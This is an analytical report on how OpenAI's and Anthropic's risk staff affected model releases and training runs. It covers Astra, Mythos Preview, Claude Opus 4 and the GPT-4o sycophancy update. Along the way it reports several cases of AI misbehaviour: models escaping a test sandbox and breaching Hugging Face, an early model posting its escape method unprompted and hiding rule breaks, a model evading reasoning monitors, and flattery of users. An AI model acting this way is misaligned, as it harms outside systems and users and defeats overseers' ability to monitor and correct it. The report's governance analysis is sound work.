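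| The work waits if nobody decides | Yes for the most serious unresolved alerts; a launch need not wait for the group | Yes if the board and the Trust must approve |
| Staff can appeal over their managers' heads | They can report breaches and problems with implementation | They can report breaches, anonymously if they wish; a director can receive complaints about the officer |
| Anyone who overrides the advice gives written reasons | Not specifically; OpenAI publishes its reasoning for major releases | Not specifically; the report must explain why the benefits justify the risk |

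Many employees of AI labs hold shares in their employers, so risk staff could become richer when a launch goes well. Neither company's framework addresses this incentive, which is the most obvious gap.

The rights of appeal are also limited, because they mainly cover breaches of the policy. At Anthropic, an employee who thinks the company followed every step but still reached the wrong conclusion about a model can criticise the draft risk report, and the criticism goes to the board. OpenAI's staff can raise concerns about how the company implements its framework, which might cover such a disagreement, but they have no comparable way to take them to the board.

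### What is known about how the labs use these powers

Very little is public about how often anyone at either company uses these powers. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that OpenAI's committee could ask for a release to be delayed until certain safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

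OpenAI usually doesn't say publicly who made a decision. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that test results and expert assessments "have led us to conclude last night" that Astra might have reached the Critical level. "Us" could mean the advisory group, the chief executive or both. It is also unclear who made the later decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, covered in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI evidently can hold back a model, but the advisory group may have persuaded a reluctant chief executive, or the chief executive may have wanted to wait anyway.

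Even a complete record of decisions would be hard to interpret without the advice that preceded them. If OpenAI's leadership accepted every recommendation the group made for a year, the group might be very influential, or it might have learned to recommend only what leadership would accept. A count of how often the group asked for changes that delayed a launch or made it more expensive would be more informative.

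Anthropic has disclosed some failures to follow its own policy. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. These disclosures show that its internal reviews can find breaches, at least minor ones, and that the company will sometimes admit them. Its policy change logs up to July 2026 contain no mention of an outside review requested by the Trust, but the logs record changes to the policy's text, so such a review might not appear in them.

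### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team was responsible for assessing whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. The reported change came weeks after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report in The Next Web and added that OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale.

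OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. At the time of that update, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

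The two accounts agree on much of the arrangement. Different senior people are responsible for different dangers, and the Financial Times placed them within existing teams, which Constantin treats as undisputed. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts disagree about whether these people still form a Preparedness team. That disagreement could be partly about wording, since a company can keep a team's name while its members work in several places, or drop the name while the same people keep working together.

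Earlier changes make it less likely that OpenAI's preparedness team was powerful when the company broke it up in July 2026. The team's head, Aleksander Mądry, had moved to a different job in July 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role there who was "empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025. By then, a spokesperson said, several teams shared the preparedness work and OpenAI had moved "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group. The group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, was deciding which safeguards were necessary. So the team had apparently lost much of its authority more than a year before the Financial Times reported its end, although it may have regained some in between. In May 2026, OpenAI still listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes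 to its governance framework, but its August statement to The Next Web named only the head of safety.

Neither account would change the formal decision rights. The advisory group recommends and the chief executive decides, whichever team runs the tests. But a reorganisation can affect what the group hears, and Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture. That worry is reasonable because some dangers come from a combination of abilities. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model with strong hacking skills that can also work alone for long periods could get around the company's monitoring and so undermine its ability to track every other risk. A cybersecurity lead and a self-improvement lead might each see only part of that danger, as Credit Suisse's two teams each saw only part of the problem with Archegos.

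OpenAI could argue that all three leads report to one person, who can combine their findings, and that specialists who work closely with developers will notice more than a separate office would. NASA's experience with Columbia supports the second point. The structure OpenAI describes also resembles the one the cases support, in which risk staff work among the developers but answer to somebody outside the project.

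Neither account gives enough detail to tell whether it really is that mixture. If the "existing teams" are all within the safety organisation, the change may be a minor reshuffle. If they are research or product teams, it matters a great deal who controls the leads' pay and promotion, because reporting to Jain would mean much less if that person were a manager with a launch to deliver. It also matters whether Jain or anyone else has to sign a single assessment covering all the dangers together before it goes to the advisory group.

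## When has an assessment changed a release or a training run?

The labs rarely reveal how their risk staff use their formal powers, but OpenAI and Anthropic have described a few decisions in enough detail for outsiders to look for an assessment's effect. The best documented are OpenAI's handling of Astra in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release a model called Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, and the extra protections Anthropic put on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In each case the company tested a model, found it more capable of harm than earlier ones, and took action, but it is less clear how much of that action was due to the tests.

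### OpenAI had an accident first

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software, the models broke out of the test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. They also got into four other services, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that OpenAI did not notice the intrusion when it happened. Astra, which had not yet been released, was not involved.

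OpenAI responded by stopping its most capable models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Engineers then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could safely resume. The company also paused some training for two weeks.

This was an accident rather than a risk assessment, though it happened during a test meant to measure danger. OpenAI concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the company had adequate protection for customers' use of its models but had not applied it to its own experiments.

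### What the Astra assessment added

On 7 August, after several days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI has given two accounts of the two-week training pause. On 18 August it named both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, and listed the pause among the results. On 1 September it wrote that it had paused the training "for two weeks after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" and did not mention Astra's test results as a reason.

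The September account fits the other dates better. The incident happened some weeks before the end of July, so a two-week pause directly after it had probably ended by 7 August. Earlier in the week of the Astra announcement, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI had therefore already slowed its research before it reached its conclusion about Astra.

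The table gives the most likely cause of each measure.

| What OpenAI did | When | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped models in research clusters from executing code or using internet tools until it had checked each case | Straight after the incident | The incident |
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | After the incident | Mainly the incident |
| Held its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Both |
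| Paused Astra work that did not meet the new controls | From 7 August | The assessment |
| Monitored all use of Astra with tools | From 7 August | The assessment |
| Limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities | At release | The assessment, though OpenAI had treated earlier models similarly |

The delay to the largest run is the hardest to attribute, because the incident and the assessment each gave OpenAI a good reason to wait. The incident had shown that a model could escape the old training environment, and the assessment suggested that the next model to escape would be better at hacking. OpenAI held the run, which was meant for future versions of Astra, until new safety and security requirements for the environment were in place.

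OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini. OpenAI may well have planned them before the accident, since companies often have security improvements waiting for funding, but it did not stop training until afterward.

The assessment delayed Astra's release by at most about four weeks, because the model was still in preparation on 7 August and came out on 3 September. The delay was probably shorter, since some ordinary testing must have remained on 7 August. OpenAI never announced a launch date, so nobody outside the company knows when Astra would otherwise have come out.

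The costs are less clear. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a sum. The 20% overhead for monitoring varies widely by workload. If OpenAI monitored half of all the work its models do, the overhead would be about 10% of the total. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the Hugging Face investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that was a cost of the accident.

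OpenAI also had political reasons to be careful. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release. The administration was designing a process for evaluating models before release, and had briefed some companies on it that week. OpenAI stood to gain by showing that it could restrain itself. It also had good reason to fear a second break-out so soon after the first, whatever its framework required. But the test results explain why the extra restrictions applied to Astra in particular, which political caution does not.

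### Did OpenAI do what its framework required?

OpenAI had promised to halt work on a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It fell short of that with Astra by letting training and tests that met the new controls continue. But it also went beyond the promise by applying its strictest security rules to all its other cyber-related work and holding back a training run for future models.

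OpenAI can reasonably argue that it complied. On 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and it specified stricter controls in the same announcement. By the time it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it had judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI therefore never publicly rated Astra Critical while considering its safeguards inadequate, so its promise to halt has still not really been tested. This timing need not be suspicious, since staff were testing the model and strengthening the safeguards in the same weeks.

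The more lasting change is to the company's internal defaults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that an Astra model has to pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent, followed by a period of restricted use.

### The evidence OpenAI had when it released Astra

The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While taking that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

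The case for the safeguards was good but less complete. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The share of attempts that got past the model's own refusals fell by about four-fifths, and other safeguards can still stop those attempts. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. It gave a model a very hard hacking task that the model could abandon to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried.

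A score of zero on a test inspired by last month's accident is only moderately reassuring. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training and to add that observing no failures does not establish reliability, so it apparently thought its original presentation needed more caution.

OpenAI released Astra despite one unfavorable finding about its monitors, which work partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI argued that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade, and that Astra was less likely than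 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. That is a fair argument, but the results still meant that a safeguard on which the release partly relied was weaker, and there is no public sign that they delayed the launch.

### Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview by choice

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it let selected organisations that maintain important software use the model only for defensive security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

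The main reason was the model's ability to hack. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. In outside tests, it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. However, it failed a simulation of an industrial control system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment.

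Anthropic said in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to restrict the model's release. Its assessment under the policy found that catastrophic risks remained low. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic expected the risk to stay low even if everyone could use the model. That assessment would have allowed a general release, but Anthropic held the model back because of findings about hacking. Anyone who checked only whether the company had crossed one of its own thresholds would have missed the restriction.

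Anthropic wrote only that "we decided", and did not name the person or committee that made the decision. It gave up nine weeks of general sales, from 7 April until it released a comparable model on 9 June. Sales to partners, at more than twice the later model's price per word, offset a little of the loss.

Another possible explanation, given that high price, is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer such a model to everybody. Computing power was scarce in June, when the company planned to include the cheaper successor in its subscriptions for just two weeks, until it had more capacity. Publicity is another possible motive, since a company's warnings about its own model can also advertise it. The software developer Simon Willison still called the security risks credible in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* and thought extra time for defenders was a reasonable trade-off.

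Neither explanation accounts for the kind of restriction the company chose. A company that was only short of computers could raise its prices or start a waiting list. It would not need to limit customers to defensive work, or to block hacking requests when it later sold a similar model to the public. The shortage may have made the decision easier, but the security findings were probably the main reason for it.

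### The 24-hour review

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from its own staff for 24 hours, keeping it away from automated coding tools, because it feared the model might damage the company's systems. Employees had been able to use earlier models as soon as tests during training showed they were ready. Specialists in alignment, security and the internal workings of models ran about a dozen sets of tests on Mythos Preview and combined the results into one recommendation. Research leaders reviewed it, lifted the block, and released the model widely within the company on 24 February.

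The review found no sign of coherent hostile goals and recommended going ahead, so its only effect was to delay the model by a day. It also missed the worst behaviour. In one test, a researcher asked an early version to escape from a sealed computer. It did, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Another version, told to end one test job, also shut down everyone else's. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. It admitted that it had not known how much risk these early versions posed when it first gave them to staff.

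Anthropic found several weaknesses in the review. The behaviour it worried about most tended to appear in very long sessions, which automated tests reproduce poorly. A small group of testers could not try as many kinds of task as the whole staff, and a one-day limit led people to look for blatant faults.

The behaviour was also so rare that reviewers could easily have missed it. Early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, reviewers who examined 10,000 interactions and recognised every case would have had only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one. They would have needed to examine about 300,000 for a 95% chance.

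Monitoring during internal use affected the model more than the review did. After seeing the incidents, Anthropic changed how it trained the model several times, and it found no clear cases of concealment in the final version. It learned what to change by letting its own staff use a riskier model and monitoring the results. Anthropic did not withdraw the model from internal use. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models" and described heavy use of the model for coding, training and security. Anthropic published it six weeks after wide internal use began and has been criticized for the delay.

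Anthropic still thought the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it with future models. That seems right if the review becomes longer or better rehearsed. A one-day check takes little effort and would probably catch an openly hostile model.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April Anthropic had decided not to offer models of this class to everyone until it had developed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try the safeguards on a less dangerous model. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards.

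On 9 June Anthropic decided that its safeguards were now sufficient and released Claude Fable 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival, and pass them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A version without some of the restrictions, Mythos 5, went only to Glasswing partners. Business customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse.

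The safeguards gave up far less value than holding back the model would have. They affected fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's early figures. Such safeguards are the kind of intermediate option that let the firm in the worked example act on a flag it would otherwise have ignored. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", so some harmless scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model. Anthropic said its reason was to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could and to narrow the safeguards afterwards.

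Anthropic itself judged whether the April condition had been met, and it wanted to sell the model. Its evidence was fairly good. Outsiders who were offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets round a model's safeguards, spent more than 1,000 hours looking and did not find one. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

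Three days after the launch, the American government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and that Anthropic suspended both for all users because it had no quick way to check nationality. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department first let Mythos 5 return to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the model had a new classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic reported that government researchers had called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

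The general public could not use either model for 19 days. None of the two labs' self-imposed holds in these cases took a released model away from its users. The government's order is not evidence about Anthropic's risk function, except that by July the safeguards were stricter than those the company had judged sufficient on 9 June.

### Claude Opus 4 and the decision made in advance

Anthropic put protections in place for Claude Opus 4 because of the danger of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its policy at the time required a stronger set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use such weapons. Anthropic explained that a model also needed these protections if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below that threshold.

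When Anthropic launched Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protections. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited a TIME report that evaluators had found Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic made the weaker claim that it could not rule out the need for the stronger protections.

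On the same day, Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, with only the baseline protections. Sonnet 4 had also improved, but its results did not come close to the threshold. This is the closest of these cases to a controlled comparison, because the same company applied the same policy to two models launched together and gave them different protections.

According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 that its next most advanced model would get the stronger protections, even if the company had not determined by then that they were necessary. Opus 4 would therefore have had them whatever its tests showed, unless a result called for something stricter, so their use is not good evidence that the tests decided the matter.

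Assessments still had some effect. Anthropic made its early decision partly because Sonnet 3.7 had shown some improvement on tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to come near the threshold soon. An assessment of one model therefore changed the protections on the next. Sonnet 4's test results probably mattered too. They were milder than Opus 4's, and the policy would have required the stronger protections for Sonnet 4 as well if the two models' results had been similar.

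Anthropic called the stronger protections for Opus 4 precautionary and noted that its policy allowed more caution than necessary. But by the company's own description, the policy also required those protections whenever it could not place a model safely below the threshold, and it could not do so for Opus 4. Anthropic had chosen to apply the protections before it turned out that the policy required them, so it is unclear from this case whether that choice or the policy was decisive.

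The protections included classifiers that block dangerous help with biological weapons, rewards for people who report ways around them, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow the theft of a file as large as the model. Anthropic described the extra computing the classifiers require as "moderate" and expected them to block some legitimate questions. It announced no delay to the launch. It had already tested the classifiers on Sonnet 3.7, offering outsiders rewards for getting past them, so the protections were ready when Opus 4 was.

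An outsider looking for delayed launches would therefore find none here. A lab that anticipates a danger and prepares for it will have fewer conspicuous delays than a lab taken by surprise, so its risk staff may appear to do less.

### Holds at other companies

Axios said the Astra announcement could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risk. Companies had held back models before for other reasons. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages during 2019, Google announced its image generator Imagen in 2022 without releasing it, and Meta withheld its speech generator Voicebox in 2023. All three cited misuse. These were research projects with few or no paying customers waiting, so holding them back cost much less than delaying Astra or Mythos Preview would.

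Outsiders cannot easily count the holds at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. If Google DeepMind's internal reviewers sent a safety case back for more work, the public might see only a launch that came a month later. Companies also choose which holds to announce, and they have more reason to publicise one that makes them look responsible, or their model look powerful, than one that reveals a mistake. The known cases therefore probably make the labs look better than a full record would.

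In August 2026 Anthropic claimed that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The absence of a pause at Anthropic could mean either that its earlier precautions had worked or that it was less worried than it should have been.

### Timing, access and safeguards

None of the three assessments ended a project. They changed when people could use a model, who could use it and with what protection.

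| | Astra | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to general release | At most about four weeks from the finding | Nine weeks until a comparable model came out | None announced |
| Access | Most advanced hacking abilities limited at first | Selected partners only | General |
| Did the framework require it? | It required safeguards; some of the training holds went further | No | Apparently, though Anthropic called it a precaution |
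| Main cost | Computing power and delayed research | Nine weeks of general sales | Some computing power and blocked questions |
| Best rival explanation | The Hugging Face incident | Scarce computing power | Anthropic had decided before it tested the model |

Mythos Preview is the most convincing example of an assessment that changed a release. No rule required the restriction, the company had not just had an embarrassing accident, and the restriction matched the danger that the tests had found. Astra's case is mixed, but the extra controls from 7 August applied to the model that had done worryingly well in its tests, and OpenAI imposed them within a day of reaching its conclusion. For Opus 4, the influential assessment was that of its predecessor.

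Training has been harder to interrupt than release, perhaps because a release has a date on which somebody has to decide, whereas training continues until somebody stops it. The clearest pause in a training run followed an accident, and the improvements to Mythos Preview's training followed incidents among Anthropic's own staff. Earlier tests had not prevented the accident or the incidents.

All these holds were also short, and each lab lifted its hold once it judged its own safeguards good enough. Both companies could see a way to sell the model within a few months. A lab would face a much more expensive choice if its tests found a danger that no available safeguard could reduce, and neither company was in that position with these three models. OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra may turn out to be a harder case.

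## When have warnings been overruled, skipped or overtaken by a launch?

An assessment probably delayed Astra's release and restricted access to Mythos Preview. In other cases a lab launched a model before its reviewers had finished or even started, or after someone inside had objected. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, partly because several of its former leaders testified under oath in spring 2026 in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders. Other labs have faced much less questioning under oath, so OpenAI's longer list of failures doesn't show that it is the most careless.

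### Microsoft tested GPT-4 without approval

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major releases of OpenAI's models. That year Microsoft tried an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board.

When The New York Times reported the test in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman first denied that it had used any OpenAI model. He then corrected himself and acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had approved this only later.

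Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the test in Musk's lawsuit and explained why it mattered as a precedent. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the episode among the red flags that led OpenAI's board to briefly fire Sam Altman in 2023. A small search experiment with GPT-4 was unlikely to hurt many people, but a company that doesn't enforce its reviews in low-stakes cases will find it harder to do so when a delay is expensive.

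In this case, the board had not reviewed the test, so it had no chance to detect any risks. Its approval was required, but nothing enforced that requirement. Microsoft had the model and the computers, so the test could go ahead even if Microsoft forgot to ask. OpenAI could instead have handed over each new model only after the board had signed off.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo need the board's approval?

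The other dispute about the Deployment Safety Board concerns what Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. In a video deposition shown in court in May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. She called his statement false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*) and answered "no" when asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). The New Yorker has identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

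Murati was well placed to know and risked prosecution if she lied. But she now runs a competing AI company and was describing a private conversation that Altman may remember differently. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and that he was confused about where Altman had got the idea. That supports her account, although a misunderstanding between Altman and his lawyers would also explain Kwon's confusion.

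Altman also testified, and Musk's lawyers attacked his credibility using testimony from Murati and other former colleagues, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). In response to the lawsuit as a whole, OpenAI said Musk wanted to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

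The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, and the judge had told the lawyers it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. No court has upheld or rejected Murati's sworn allegation that Altman misled her.

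Even on the most charitable reading, two senior executives could disagree about whether a model needed a safety review, and one of them was relying on the other's account of the lawyers' advice. Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, testified to growing doubts about whether the board of OpenAI's non-profit was really overseeing the business, Piedmont Exedra reported. OpenAI's current framework is better on this point because the Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases, and a committee decision at least leaves a written record.

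### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 after a hurried review. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its tests for severe dangers into a single week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. One employee told the newspaper that "we basically failed at the process".

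OpenAI's spokeswoman denied that the company had cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper the tests had been adequate, though the company was rethinking how it did them.

Both could be true. OpenAI rated GPT-4o no higher than medium risk in the system card it published that August, and nobody has shown that another month of testing would have changed the rating. The fixed date is more worrying than having only a week to test. If the testers had found something ambiguous on the sixth day, they would have had to persuade executives to cancel an announced event based on a result they had no time to repeat. As in the worked example, risk staff need stronger evidence to stop a model once its date is announced, and rushed testing makes that evidence harder to get.

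The pressure apparently continued into 2025. In April, the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to examine a new OpenAI model now had days. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That is a reasonable answer for tests a computer can score, but less convincing when experts need time to find out what a new model can be persuaded to do.

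### The update that felt wrong to testers

The clearest case of decision-makers receiving a warning and overruling it is OpenAI's release of its 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The best evidence is the company's own account, published a week later. The update made ChatGPT flatter users, praise bad ideas, fuel users' anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users seemed to like the change in an A/B test, which compares people using the new version with people using the old one. Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users, so the testers had no score to support their concern. OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold the update on the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update because of the users' reactions, and later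 called this "the wrong call".

The users' reactions were poor evidence of whether the testers were right. A model that flatters people will do well in any test of whether people like it, so good scores were to be expected even if the testers were right. One cause of the problem was that OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably also favoured agreeable answers. The ratings and the test both measured what users liked, but OpenAI in effect treated them as independent evidence that the model was fine.

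OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night, two days after the launch, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It then made several promises about its launch reviews:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch.
- It would do so on the basis of testers' judgement, even when the A/B tests looked good.
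- It would add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version before everyone else.

The new sycophancy tests lasted at least until the next major model, GPT-5. OpenAI published the results in the model's system card in August 2025, and the main version scored a little over a third as high as GPT-4o (a lower score is better). It is much harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI has kept its promise to listen to testers, because they wouldn't see a launch that OpenAI blocked on the testers' advice. The commercial pressure came back. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that the head of ChatGPT had told staff the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and that a memo had set a target of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

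### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages, published the story on 29 September, and *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced its opening. Employees also told the newspaper that OpenAI had added no security measures in response, an allegation that the emails do not prove.

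By then OpenAI had published its own technical report on the breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* summarises the dates. In late May an internal team noticed that models under test were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to AI agents using a message board the agents had improvised, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

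OpenAI has admitted that it missed and failed to act on several signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That is a smaller admission than agreeing that executives turned down a request for better monitoring. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty members of Congress complained in October that OpenAI had left the employees' warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter about the breach.

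The case against OpenAI is stronger from late May than at the time of the emails. Executives at a large company receive many warnings, and these would be much less famous if nothing had gone wrong. But from late May, models were already getting out, so nobody had to predict that one might. Stopping the tests for a few days to repair the flaw would have been a small disruption compared with what followed.

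The June alert also suggests that the monitoring the employees wanted might not have been enough. A tool raised the alarm, but the work continued because no rule required it to stop. OpenAI later fixed this with a rule that a serious alert stops the run unless staff can clear it. Constantin reported that OpenAI replayed the incident through its new monitors in late October, and they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built those monitors after it knew what the breach looked like, and a replay cannot show whether anyone would have acted on the alert.

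### Was Anthropic late with its analysis of Mythos Preview?

Anthropic's best-documented lapse of this kind, if it was one, concerns when it told the public about a risk. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, then in force, required it to publish a discussion of a new model's risks when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an in-house model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

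| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic gave its staff wide access to Mythos Preview |
| Some weeks before 7 April | The first outside partners began using it |
| 25 March | The 30 days ran out, if Anthropic had made its determination on 24 February |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced the model and published the discussion |

*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company probably broke the rule on public deployment. Its reasoning is that if giving the model to about 40 more organisations in April counted as public deployment, then so did giving it to the early partners weeks earlier. Those partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a misbehaving model could use their systems to do enormous damage.

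A commenter disagreed, arguing that "public deployment" naturally means that ordinary people can use the model, and they couldn't. On that reading, this rule did not require Anthropic to publish anything, and it published its analysis voluntarily.

The closest Anthropic has come to answering the criticism is a passage in the system card, written before the criticism was made. Anthropic cites the rule there as its reason for publishing the analysis, which suggests that it thought the rule applied. But it also paraphrases the rule's trigger, changing when "we publicly deploy" a model to when "we release" one. Under the looser wording, the partners' early access looks even more like a breach. The passage may also be left over from a time when Anthropic expected a general release, as the commenter suspected. The post's case is more persuasive, since Anthropic can hardly object to being held to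 a rule it cited as its reason for publishing, but the case depends on a word that Anthropic had not defined.

The 30-day rule is even harder to apply. It set no deadline for the determination that starts the 30 days. If Anthropic decided after 8 March that the model was risky enough to trigger the rule, or never decided that, it did not miss the deadline. People can also argue indefinitely about whether the higher, but still very low, alignment risk that Anthropic reported is a "significant" increase. The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's own models, and got the answer that the case for a breach was strong, but the author was less sure. In the July version of the policy, the 30 days still start only when Anthropic makes the determination.

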